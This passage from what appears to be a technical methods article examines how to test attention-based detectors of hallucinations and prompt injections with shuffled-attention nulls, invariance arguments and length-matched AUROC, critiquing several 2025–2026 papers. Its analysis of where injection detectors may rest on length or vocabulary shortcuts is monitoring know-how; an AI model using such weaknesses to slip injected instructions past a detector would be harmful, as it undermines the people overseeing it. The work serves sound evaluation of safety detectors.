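A probe for detecting harmful requests shows why that last step is necessary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained the probe on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probe reads the average activation of the last eight tokens. Across the models tested, it beat the best classifier that used only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on held-out groups of these prompts. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, its advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and it flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

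A random network would be a poor substitute for the text classifier in this comparison. Its last eight activations would mostly reflect the last eight tokens, with untrained attention mixing in earlier words, so it could score low even if keywords earlier in the prompt revealed the label. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes models to detect benchmark questions they saw in training. Its two classes come from different sets of items, as attacks and benign prompts usually do, so it requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

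## How can attention be shuffled, and what does each shuffle destroy?

Unlike the random-network control, which replaces the model's weights, a shuffled-attention test keeps the trained model and rearranges the attention weights that a detector reads. If the detector's AUROC falls, it relied on something that the shuffle destroyed. But an attention matrix can be shuffled in many ways, and two shuffles of the same matrix can give opposite results. A claim that a detector survives "shuffled attention" therefore means little without a list of the properties the shuffle kept.

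| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap whole attention matrices between prompts | Everything inside each matrix, including its size | The link between a matrix and its prompt's label |
| Permute the weights within each row's allowed positions | Each row's set of weights | Which tokens receive the large weights, and so the attention degrees |
| Rewire with fixed row sums and attention degrees | How much attention each token gives and receives in total | Which token attends to which |
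| Relabel rows and columns together | The network's structure, apart from the order of its tokens | Token positions and roles |
| Permute heads or layers | The set of matrices for the prompt | Which head or layer produced each matrix |
| Reorder the input tokens and rerun the model | Length and word counts | Word order, and with it the meaning, the activations and every attention matrix |

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so row i of the attention matrix has i allowed positions and zeros elsewhere. A within-row shuffle has to stay inside those positions, because the model could never produce a matrix with weight outside them.

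Reordering the input is the crudest test in the table. It can turn an injected instruction into incoherent text that is no longer an attack but is still labeled as one. If a detector keeps its AUROC on such text, it probably relies on vocabulary or length.

Network scientists have also long had to choose what to keep when they randomise a network. *Spectral estimation for detecting low-dimensional structure in networks using arbitrary null models* (2019) notes that the choice of null model defines the type of structure an analysis can detect. The configuration model, a common family of null models, randomises a network but keeps every node's degree. The rewiring in the table likewise keeps every token's degree.

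### Swapping whole matrices between prompts

Suppose a detector reads one row of features x_i for each prompt i, which has label y_i. Shuffling the feature rows with a permutation π gives the pairs (x_π(i), y_i). Shuffling the labels with the inverse permutation σ gives the same pairs in a different order, (x_j, y_σ(j)). If rows are swapped only within the training set and within the test set, the two tests have the same null distribution, and reporting both adds no evidence. The rules for grouped data also apply, so ten variants of one document have to move together.

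This equivalence fails when the detector has other inputs. For tool calls, Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, computes smoothness from both attention and activations:

S = 1 − Tr(XᵀLX) / (λ_max ‖X‖²).

X holds one activation vector per token. L is the Laplacian of the attention network, which is a diagonal matrix of the tokens' total link weights minus the matrix of link weights, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L. If an evaluator swaps only the attention matrices between prompts, each prompt keeps its own activations and label, so the detector can still use any information in the activations. The swap tests whether the detector needs the attention and activations to come from the same prompt. The swapped prompts must have the same number of tokens, since otherwise the dimensions of L and X don't match.

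### The invariance rule

A shuffle cannot test a feature that it leaves unchanged. If f(s(A)) = f(A) for every attention matrix A and every shuffle s, the detector gives each prompt the same score as before. Its AUROC therefore stays the same in all m shuffles, so b = m and p = 1. Because any data would give this result, it shows neither that the signal is robust nor that the detector failed the test.

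Row entropy is the simplest case. It measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij.

The sum has one term per weight, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. The row (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.28 in any order, so a within-row shuffle can't test a detector based on row entropy. The same holds for a row's largest weight or any other measure of how concentrated the row is. (Noël also uses a feature called spectral entropy, but that one depends on the activations and the whole attention network, so a within-row shuffle does change it.)

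Restricting a shuffle can leave more quantities unchanged. Attention Tracker's focus score compares the final token's attention to the instruction with its attention to the external data. A shuffle that moves weights only within the instruction tokens and within the data tokens leaves both totals unchanged. Testing the focus score requires moving weights between the two groups.

Even after a full within-row shuffle, the focus score could still detect attacks by their length. If the instruction and the data fill all the allowed positions, the shuffled score equals, on average, the instruction's share of the tokens. With 20 instruction tokens and 80 data tokens, that share is 0.20. If an injection adds 40 tokens to the data, it falls to 0.14.

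### Eigenvalues and the order of tokens

An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which det(A − λI) = 0. Detectors that treat attention as a network often use eigenvalues because they summarise its overall structure. Relabelling the tokens means applying the same permutation to the rows and the columns, which gives PAPᵀ for some permutation matrix P. Since PPᵀ = I,

det(PAPᵀ − λI) = det(P(A − λI)Pᵀ) = det(A − λI),

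and the eigenvalues stay the same. Relabelling therefore looks like a drastic shuffle, since it scatters weights all over the matrix, but it can't test a detector that reads only eigenvalues.

Singular values, a related summary of a matrix, don't change even if the rows and columns get different permutations. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, use the second singular value to look for hallucinations. They first divide each weight by the square root of the receiving token's attention degree. A value near 1 means the attention network has a bottleneck, with little attention flowing between two of its parts. Permuting rows and columns can't change this value either.

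Relabelling only the attention matrix tests some of the four features in Noël's detector but not others. The Fiedler value, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, doesn't change. Smoothness usually changes, because the attention links no longer match the activation vectors, but it stays the same if the evaluator relabels the activations in the same way.

### What LapEigvals measures

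The invariance can be hard to see from a method's description. LapEigvals, a hallucination detector, takes its name from the eigenvalues of a Laplacian, which suggests that it summarises the whole attention network. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, define the Laplacian for each head as L = D − A. The diagonal matrix D contains each token's attention degree divided by the number of tokens that give it any weight. Writing c_i for the degree of token i in a text of n tokens, the entries are

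d_ii = c_i / (n − i + 1),

because token i can receive attention from itself and the n − i tokens after it.

The attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, and subtracting it from a diagonal matrix leaves L with the same shape. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are therefore those entries:

λ_i = c_i / (n − i + 1) − a_ii.

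Here a_ii is the token's self-attention, the weight it gives to itself. The method keeps the largest few values from every head, joins them into one long vector, compresses it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis and trains a logistic regression on them. Across six question-answering datasets and three language models, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.693 to 0.889.

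*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a later paper from the same group, points out that the first term in the formula is the sink score, the average attention a token receives from later tokens. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that attracts a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. (The 2026 formula divides by n − i, which would be zero for the last token, so this section uses the 2025 count.) LapEigvals therefore measures sink score minus self-attention.

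The group's newer detector, SinkProbe, drops the second term and uses only the largest sink scores. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of language model and hallucination benchmark, usually by less than 2%. Such small margins over LapEigvals and the other attention-based methods are unsurprising if all these detectors use similar information.

Both detectors use almost none of the detail in an attention matrix. A 100-token matrix whose rows each sum to 1 has 4,950 weights that can vary freely. Fixing every attention degree and every self-attention weight still leaves (n − 2)(n − 3)/2 = 4,753 of them free. Changing those weights can redirect most of the attention between tokens without changing either detector's features.

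### A four-token example

The smallest matrix that allows such a change has four tokens. Let the first two rows be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). The rewiring moves 0.1 of token 3's attention from token 2 to token 1, and 0.1 of token 4's attention from token 1 to token 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
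| Attention degrees | 2.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Self-attention | 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| LapEigvals values | −0.325, 0.067, 0, 0 | −0.325, 0.067, 0, 0 |
| Entropy of row 3 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Focus score, with token 1 as instruction and tokens 2 and 3 as data | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Token 1 receives 0.1 more attention from token 3 and 0.1 less from token 4, so its degree is still 2.7. Token 2 has the opposite changes. The row sums and the diagonal also stay fixed, so the LapEigvals values can't change, although the row entropy and the focus score do.

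A full rewiring repeats this move many times with random rows, columns and amounts, never letting a weight fall below zero. To keep self-attention (the diagonal) fixed, both columns must come earlier in the sequence than both rows. If the evaluator lets the diagonal change, the rewiring can test the self-attention part of LapEigvals, but it still can't affect SinkProbe.

Attention sinks can make a rewiring change the attention matrix less than it appears to. If the first token receives 95% of the attention in every row, only the remaining 5% can move much, so the rewired matrix will resemble the original. The evaluator should report how much weight moved, because a small drop in AUROC may only reflect a small change to the matrix.

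A within-row shuffle can't change row entropy, but it usually changes attention degree and self-attention. Over many shuffles, each weight in row i averages 1/i, so token j's average attention degree is the sum of 1/i from i = j to n. For four tokens, the averages are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. These averages depend only on position and length, although the variation around them still reflects how concentrated the rows were.

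### Symmetrised matrices

Noël's method first makes the matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose:

W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2.

The link between tokens 3 and 1 then has the same weight in both directions. W is no longer triangular, so its Laplacian's eigenvalues depend on all the links together. In the four-token example, the rewiring preserves every token's total link weight, (1 + c_i)/2, but lowers the Fiedler value from 0.568 to 0.549. A degree-preserving rewiring can therefore test this feature, but not LapEigvals.

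The second singular value also changes with rewiring. Dahlem and colleagues illustrate this with two matrices in which every row and every column sums to 1. The second singular value is 1 for the identity matrix, where each token attends only to itself, and 0 for a uniform matrix, where each token attends equally to all tokens.

Dahlem and colleagues prove that any measure based only on an attention matrix's singular values, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetrised form, has the same value for the matrix and its transpose. Such a measure can't show which of two tokens attends to the other. Their paper includes LapEigvals in this class and describes it as using a symmetrised graph, but this conflicts with the definition by Binkowski and colleagues. Under that definition, transposing the matrix would replace the attention degrees with row sums, which are all 1, so the features would usually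 change. The choice of shuffle depends on how the detector computes its features, which an evaluator should check in its code.

The next table applies the rule to these features and to two others from hallucination detectors. LLM-Check averages the logarithm of the self-attention weights. Lookback Lens compares the average attention to the answer so far with the average attention to the prompt.

| Feature | Can a within-row shuffle change it? | Can rewiring with fixed degrees and self-attention change it? | Can relabelling the tokens change it? |
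|---|---|---|---|
| Average row entropy | No | Yes | No |
| LLM-Check's self-attention score | Yes | No | No |
| LapEigvals | Yes | No | No |
| Second singular value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fiedler value after symmetrising | Yes | Yes | No |
| Focus score or lookback ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the boundary between the text's parts stays in place |

### Comparing each prompt with its own shuffles

Dahlem and colleagues use shuffled matrices in a different way. For each answer in a hallucination benchmark, they generate 50 null matrices with matched entropy and calculate

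z = (real feature − mean of the null features) / standard deviation of the null features.

They then compute the AUROC of the z-scores. They run a similar analysis with null matrices that preserve attention degrees.

If the AUROC of the z-scores falls to chance, the properties that the shuffle preserved can account for the signal, because subtracting the null average has removed it. This is the opposite of the test on shuffled features, where a fall to chance means that the detector needed what the shuffle destroyed. The z-scores also make violations of the invariance rule visible, because a feature that the shuffle can't change has a standard deviation of zero across the null matrices, which leaves z undefined.

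### Permuting heads and layers

Whether shuffling heads matters depends on how the detector combines them. Noël averages all the heads in a layer, so permuting them changes nothing. Dahlem and colleagues pool their measures over all heads and layers, so rearranging either leaves their features unchanged. LapEigvals and SinkProbe give each head its own place in the feature vector, and which head a value comes from can matter a great deal. In one test on maths problems, a version of SinkProbe that favoured sparse solutions used only 38 of its 6,720 features.

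For detectors of this second kind, the permutation has to differ between prompts. If every prompt gets the same permutation, the features only change columns, and a refitted logistic regression can learn their weights in the new columns. Permuting separately for each prompt breaks the link between a feature column and a particular head. Swapping heads only within a layer tests whether the exact head matters, and swapping whole layers tests whether depth matters.

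Averaging also affects the other shuffles. If an evaluator shuffles each row separately in 32 heads and then averages the heads, the large weights land in different positions, so the average becomes much flatter than any average of the real heads and its row entropy rises. Using the same permutation for a given row in every head prevents this flattening. Averaging preserves row sums and attention degrees either way, because the sum of an average is the average of the sums.

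### Shuffling extracted matrices or changing the forward pass

The simplest procedure is to run the model normally, copy its attention matrices and shuffle the copies. The model's activations and answer stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the detector's features. Storage can be a problem, because at two bytes per attention weight, the matrices of 1,024 heads take about 2 GB for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens. It is usually easier to shuffle each layer's matrices as the model produces them and store only the features.

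An evaluator can instead insert the shuffled weights into the model while it runs, which is called intervening in the forward pass. Each head uses its attention weights to combine value vectors, one for each token it can attend to, and later layers build on the result. The intervention therefore changes the activations and the attention matrices in every later layer. Of the two procedures, only this one can test an activation probe, because shuffling a copy of the attention leaves the activations unchanged.

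But the invariances derived above don't extend to later layers under an intervention. Rewiring layer 5 with fixed degrees can't change LapEigvals in that layer, but it changes the input to layer 6, where the degrees may then shift. A fall in AUROC would then be hard to attribute to any one property of attention.

The shuffle may also push the model into a state it never normally reaches. Sinks such as the first token often have small value vectors, so a head can give them most of its attention without much effect on its output. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.19. Swapping the two weights raises that limit to 0.91 without changing the row's entropy.

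If the model writes a new answer after the intervention, the old label may no longer be right. Dahlem and colleagues avoid generation by feeding the model fixed, labelled answers from the benchmark in a single pass. The same approach would keep the text and its label unchanged during an intervention.

Intervening on the model is a better way to answer causal questions. Binkowski and colleagues describe sink scores as a correlational signal and suggest manipulating sinks, for example by disabling heads, to see whether hallucinations become less common. Shuffling extracted matrices can't answer that question because it doesn't change what the model writes.

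### Refitting the detector or freezing it

An evaluator can apply the original detector to the shuffled features or train a new one on them. The original detector may fail only because its input is unfamiliar. For example, a linear probe that subtracts head B's feature from head A's might have an AUROC of 0.95. If the evaluator swaps the two heads' features for every prompt, the original probe's AUROC falls to 0.05. The features still contain the same information, and a new probe trained on them would score 0.95 again.

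The measured effect of a shuffle also depends on the metric. If a shuffle adds the same amount to a feature in every prompt, it shifts all of a frozen linear probe's scores equally. The probe's AUROC stays the same, but its accuracy at the old threshold may fall sharply. If the shift varies with prompt length, the AUROC can change too.

Refitting shows whether the shuffled features still carry information that this type of detector can use. The evaluator has to repeat every fitted step, as in a shuffled-label test, and also shuffle the test features. For LapEigvals, that means redoing the principal component analysis and the logistic regression, and choosing the number of values per head again from the five settings that Binkowski and colleagues tried. Freezing the existing detector is still useful for measuring how much it depends on the original arrangement. If the frozen detector fails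 and the refitted one succeeds, the information has survived in a form that the frozen detector didn't learn.

The p-value formula for shuffled labels is hard to apply to shuffled attention. It would require that, under the null hypothesis, the real order of the weights is as likely as any shuffled order. Real attention violates this, because first tokens tend to receive large weights in almost any prompt. A small p-value could mean only that attention has its typical shape, so how far AUROC falls is more informative.

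Even if the AUROC falls after refitting, the arrangement of attention may not differ between attacks and benign inputs. Suppose every token after the first gives 90% of its attention to the first token in attacks and 70% in benign prompts. The arrangement is the same in both classes, and SinkProbe's features separate the classes perfectly. A within-row shuffle scatters the large weights over different columns and blurs the sink scores, so the AUROC can fall. But a detector that read only the largest weight in each row would separate the classes perfectly before and after the shuffle.

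Sorting each row could help distinguish these cases. The evaluator places the largest weight on the first token, the next largest on the second, and so on, then refits the detector. Sorting discards the original arrangement, as a shuffle does, but adds no randomness. In the example, SinkProbe would still separate the classes perfectly, because they differ in how concentrated the attention is.

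## What have shuffled-attention tests shown?

The main results come from hallucination benchmarks, and there is much less evidence on attacks. Dahlem and colleagues compared two features of real attention matrices with the same features of randomised ones. Attention degree explained nearly everything one feature could detect, but only part of what the other could.

### The two features

Both features measure how easily attention crosses from one part of a text to another. Dahlem and colleagues turn each head's attention matrix into a network that contains every token twice, once as a source of attention and once as a target. The attention weights are the links between sources and targets.

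The first feature is conductance. Suppose the network is split into two sides. Each giver adds its row sum to the volume of its side, and each receiver adds its attention degree. The conductance of the split is

φ = (weight of the links that cross the split) / (volume of the smaller side),

and the conductance of the head is the lowest value over all possible splits. A low value means that attention has a bottleneck.

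The previous section's four-token example can be split with tokens 1 and 2 on one side and tokens 3 and 4 on the other. Token 3 gives 0.8 of its attention to the first two tokens and token 4 gives 0.7, so the total weight crossing the split is 1.5. The side with tokens 3 and 4 has a volume of 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, so the conductance is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

A text of ordinary length has too many possible splits to check them all. Dahlem and colleagues therefore use a singular vector of the matrix to order the givers and receivers, and check only the splits that cut this order in two. The result is an estimate, and the true minimum may be lower.

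The second feature is σ2, the second singular value of the degree-scaled attention matrix from the previous section. The Cheeger inequality ties it to conductance:

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ2 ≤ 2φ.

A head with a conductance of 0.1 must therefore have a σ2 between 0.80 and 0.995. The two features were even more closely related in practice. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, their averages over all heads and layers had a correlation of −0.99 across the answers in a benchmark.

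### Two meanings of "near chance"

Dahlem and colleagues used the z-scores described in the previous section, which standardise each real feature against randomised versions of the same matrix. They did not run a detector on shuffled attention. A score near chance has opposite meanings in these two kinds of test.

To see why, we can write a prompt's feature as g + s, where g is the feature's average over the prompt's own shuffled matrices and s is the remainder. The average g therefore depends only on the properties that the shuffle keeps, and s comes from the real arrangement of the weights. Recomputing the feature on shuffled attention leaves g, while standardising the feature leaves s.

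In the table's example, g and s are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Positives are one unit higher than negatives in the part named in the first column. The shuffled values have the same spread for every prompt.

| Where the classes differ | AUROC of the real feature | AUROC of the average over shuffles | AUROC of the standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
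| Only in g, which the shuffle keeps | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Only in s, which the shuffle destroys | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| In both | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A claim that a detector "fell to 0.51 under a degree-preserving shuffle" is ambiguous unless its author says which score was measured. If a feature recomputed on shuffled attention falls to chance, the signal came from the structure that the shuffle destroyed, whereas the same fall in a standardised score means that the property the shuffle kept can explain the signal.

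The second row also shows that standardising can improve a detector. If g varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to the label, subtracting it removes noise, which here raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76.

### Nulls with matched entropy

Dahlem and colleagues ran their null experiments on four small models, each with at most about 250 million parameters: GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5. Flan-T5 has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The team measured attention within the decoder and from the decoder to the prompt (cross-attention), but not within the encoder. On larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the team tested only the features themselves.

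The paper uses three benchmarks: HaluEval, with 10,000 examples; TruthfulQA, with 817; and MedHallu, a medical benchmark, with 1,000. The models read answers supplied by the benchmarks, so the tests measured how a model's attention responds to a false answer. Its attention may be different when it makes a mistake itself.

The 50 null matrices for each answer had the same entropy as the real attention and obeyed the same constraints, but lacked its learned structure. The main text specifies what the nulls preserve but leaves the sampling method to a supplement. Such nulls can be built by shuffling the weights within each row or by drawing new weights with the same entropy, which would also change a row's largest weight.

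These are the AUROCs on HaluEval, before and after standardising:

| Attention | Conductance | σ2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.69 → 0.77 (+0.08) | 0.70 → 0.79 (+0.09) |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 → 0.75 (+0.05) | 0.73 → 0.72 (−0.01) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.97 → 0.94 (−0.03) | 0.98 → 0.96 (−0.02) |
| Flan-T5, cross-attention | 0.97 → 0.97 (no change) | 0.97 → 0.92 (−0.05) |
| Flan-T5, decoder | 0.95 → 0.97 (+0.02) | 0.97 → 0.97 (no change) |

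Matching entropy removed very little of the signal because entropy carried almost none of it. On HaluEval, the mean attention entropy of hallucinated and correct answers differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (an AUROC of about 0.51), whereas their conductance differed by 2.6 standard deviations.

Dahlem and colleagues use the result to answer the objection that the features separate the classes only because estimates from short texts behave differently from estimates from long ones. The result weakens that objection but does not rule it out. Each null matrix is as long as the real one, so subtracting the null average corrects for the feature's expected value at that length. But if the null values vary less in longer texts, the same deviation from that average gives a larger standardised score, and length can still help to separate the classes.

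The paper also states that standardising improves AUROC by 6 to 8 points. A table caption limits this claim to nulls with matched entropy and to the models that started with lower AUROCs, BERT and GPT-2. Even for these models the claim is only roughly right, since BERT gained 8 points on conductance and 9 on σ2, while GPT-2 gained 5 on conductance and lost 1 on σ2. Across the table's ten comparisons, four scores rose, four fell and two stayed the same.

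Elsewhere, the paper credits the same improvement to both kinds of null, including the one that preserves attention degrees. This can't be right for conductance, because its standardised score fell almost to chance under that null. The data fit the caption's version instead, in which the null removed some noise and little signal, as in the second row of the earlier example.

### Nulls with the same attention degrees

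The second kind of null keeps the total attention that each token receives but randomises which tokens it comes from. Under this null, the standardised score had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57 for conductance and 0.72 to 0.80 for σ2. So the total attention each token receives accounts for most of what conductance detects, while σ2 also responds to something in how the weights are arranged.

Dahlem and colleagues explain the first result by pointing out that tokens with high degrees dominate the volume of their side. In models where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, there is also an exact reason for some splits. Suppose a split puts the first t of n tokens on one side. Those tokens can give attention only to each other, which accounts for exactly t units of the attention they receive. If their attention degrees add up to D, the other D − t units must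 come from later tokens and cross the split. The conductance of the split is therefore

(D − t) / min(t + D, 2n − t − D).

This formula uses only attention degrees and token counts, so a degree-preserving null can't change its value. In the four-token example, t = 2 and D = 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5, which again gives 0.6. The rewiring leaves this value at 0.6 but raises σ2 from 0.52 to 0.57.

Splits that don't follow the order of the text can still change, as can any split in BERT, where tokens also attend to later ones. The degrees therefore don't fully determine the conductance estimate. But the formula shows why a seemingly complex measure of the whole network can contain little more than a list of column sums.

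The near-chance AUROC of 0.57 for conductance may or may not be noise, depending on how many answers it comes from. A useless score could easily reach 0.57 with 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, but with 500 of each, 0.57 would be 3.8 standard deviations above 0.5. The paper also usually reports AUROC in whichever direction works better. If it did so here, even a useless score would tend to have an AUROC slightly above 0.5.

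The other weakness is that the conductance values are estimates found by a search, which σ2 does not need. On null matrices, the estimates were within a factor of two of the true minimum. An error of that size matters little when the classes are far apart, but it could hide a small difference that remains after accounting for attention degree, so conductance itself may carry some information beyond degree that the estimates miss.

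σ2's better result doesn't make it a much better detector, either. In Pythia-160M the two features are almost interchangeable before standardising, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97 on HaluEval. They differ only in the small part of their variation that attention degree doesn't explain.

Dahlem and colleagues present σ2's remaining signal as a prediction of their theory, but the theorem they cite is too weak for that. Let κ be the largest attention degree divided by the smallest. Under the theorem, dividing a square attention matrix by its degrees changes the second singular value by at most √κ − 1. In the four-token example, κ is 2.7 / 0.1 = 27 and the limit is 4.2, although σ2 can't exceed 1. An upper limit on the change also can't show that any signal will remain. The support for σ2 therefore comes from the experiment.

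The paper lists another check, Sinkhorn projection, which repeatedly rescales a matrix until every row and column sums to 1. This removes all differences in attention degree and could be informative for BERT. It can't work for GPT-2 or Pythia if it runs to completion, because their attention weights above the diagonal are all zero. The only such matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is the one in which each token attends only to itself, so every prompt would end up with that matrix and a σ2 of 1.

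### Shuffling one set of features and keeping another

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) use a different kind of shuffle to study how attention sinks develop. They predict whether the first token will soon become a sink in a later layer. By their main definition, a sink has formed when at least half of a layer's heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over the tokens from position 16 onwards. The layer where this happens can vary between prompts. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40.

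Yang and Song compared a classifier that used only measures of the current attention with one that also used spectral features of the activations. These features summarise how the variation between tokens is spread over different directions. They compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the layer's depth in the network.

For sinks that would form in the next layer, attention alone had an average precision of 0.857. Adding the spectral features raised this to 0.913, a gain of 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.087).

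Their checks include a null that shuffles prompts. If the shuffle gives each prompt the spectral features of another prompt in the same model and layer, but leaves its attention features and label in place, the classifier still has all the information that produced 0.857. Its scores should therefore centre near that value, or slightly below because the useless features add noise. This null is the right standard for judging whether the spectral features add anything, and its high score doesn't indicate a leak. Comparing 0.913 with the share of positives, the usual chance level for average precision, would credit the spectral features with skill that comes from attention.

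Spectral features shuffled within a model and layer may still identify that model and layer, which would help with prediction if sinks are about to form more often in some layers than in others. To address this, Yang and Song also ranked prompts separately within each model and layer. Under this ranking, adding the spectral features raised average precision by 0.107 for sinks that formed within two layers and by 0.053 for those that formed within three, but made no clear difference for those that formed within four.

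The size of the effect varied between sets of prompts. On 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the estimated gain for sinks exactly two layers away was 0.102, but its confidence interval included zero. Yang and Song therefore do not claim that the spectral features are a universal warning sign.

They also tested whether the activations affect the sinks. After a layer had computed its attention, they changed the strength of different directions in its activations and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size, which served as the null. The targeted change weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The comparison shows that the effect depends on which directions change and isn't just a response to disturbance.

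### Attention-graph fracture and prompt injection

Neither study tests a detector of attacks. The closest result is in *Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its title resembles that of Noël's work on faulty tool calls, but it is about prompt injection. It also treats attention as a network, and its central claim is that a successful injection must make the network's algebraic connectivity collapse. Algebraic connectivity, also called the Fiedler value, is zero when a network falls into separate pieces, hence the term "fracture".

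The detector is a probe that combines several network measures from each layer. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It beat DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier, on two of three benchmarks. On the benchmark where wording was the least useful clue, it reached 0.965, compared with 0.951 for TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word frequencies, weighted toward rare words.

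That margin of 0.014 is narrow. With 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, for example, an AUROC near 0.96 would have a standard error of about 0.013. The TF-IDF score also shows that word frequencies separate the classes well even on this benchmark.

According to the abstract, the probe never reads the input text, but the network measures can still reflect the text's vocabulary and length because the language model computes its attention from that text. The abstract reports neither a shuffled-label test nor a shuffled-attention test, and a high AUROC for a probe with many inputs doesn't show that falling connectivity produces the score.

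A degree-preserving null would test the fracture claim directly. If the standardised connectivity still separated injections from benign prompts, the arrangement of attention would matter beyond the amount each token receives. If it separated them no better than chance, attention degree could explain the original separation, and a simpler detector based on column sums might do as well. The conductance result makes the second outcome plausible, since conductance and connectivity both measure how easily a network splits into parts.

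But results on hallucinations are a poor guide to attacks. An injection adds a competing instruction to the text, whereas the hallucination benchmarks vary whether an answer is true. The difference in conductance between hallucinated and correct answers can change direction even from one hallucination benchmark to another. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers had lower conductance than correct ones on HaluEval, by 2.6 standard deviations, but higher conductance on MedHallu, by 0.3.

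## Which simpler explanations need a matched control?

A detector can pass a shuffled-label test by using a shortcut, such as the greater length of the attacks. To test whether it relies on length, an evaluator has to hold length fixed and check whether the detector still separates the classes. This is called matching. The degree-preserving null in the previous section held attention degree fixed in the same way.

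An evaluator can build pairs of inputs that share the suspected property, or compare only the inputs that already share it. It also helps to run a simple baseline classifier that uses only that property. Matching matters most when this baseline scores well.

| Suspected shortcut | How to hold it fixed | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare inputs of similar length | Token count |
| Vocabulary | Pair attacks with benign inputs that use the same terms | Word-frequency classifier |
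| Topic | Pair harmful and legitimate requests on one subject | Classifier that sees only the topic |
| Template | Put both classes in the same wrapper | Classifier that sees only the template's name |
| Data source | Draw both classes from the same source | Text classifier that never queries the model |
| Presence of an injection | Compare obeyed injections with ignored ones | Injection detector |

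### Length

In some hallucination benchmarks, the length of an answer predicts whether it is false. Dahlem and colleagues took 300 examples from each of three benchmarks and found that answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Attack datasets can have the same problem, because an injection adds text to a document.

Attention features are easily affected by text length. If the token at position i spreads its attention evenly over the i positions it can attend to, its attention to itself is 1/i. The average self-attention is then 0.37 in a text of 7 tokens and 0.13 in a text of 31. A detector that uses self-attention would score these two texts differently even if the model had learned nothing.

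Dividing a feature by some function of length may not remove its correlation with length. In GPT-2, one of the spectral features that Dahlem's team examined had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing the feature by the square root of the length overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.61.

The team instead calculates a length-controlled AUROC, which compares answers only with others of similar length.

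1. Count the tokens in each answer, leaving out the prompt.
2. Sort the answers by length into bins of equal size. Use the smallest number of bins that gives every bin at least 25 positive-negative pairs and keeps the rank correlation between score and length within ±0.10 in each bin.
3. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and replace each score with its distance from the line.
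4. Compute the AUROC of these adjusted scores in each bin.
5. Average the results, giving bin b the weight

w_b = n1_b n0_b / Σ n1 n0,

where n1_b and n0_b are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in the bin, and the sum covers all bins.

6. Report the result or 1 minus the result, whichever is larger.

This procedure reduces the AUROC of response length itself to about 0.50, or chance, as it should. The attention features kept a length-controlled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 in the configurations that Dahlem and colleagues highlight, so length doesn't explain all of their signal. But length had inflated some scores considerably, with the largest fall from raw to length-controlled AUROC being 0.28. The fall was 0.13 for conductance in Pythia-160M on HaluEval and about 0.09 for features of the model's activations, while the AUROC for the entropy of its output probabilities barely changed.

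The method works poorly where the classes hardly overlap in length. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. The made-up example below has a similar pattern, with 100 answers in each bin.

| Length | Hallucinated | Correct | Pairs | Weight | AUROC in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 4 | 96 | 384 | 9% | 0.60 |
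| Second | 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 47% | 0.70 |
| Third | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 42% | 0.72 |
| Longest | 99 | 1 | 99 | 2% | 0.50 |

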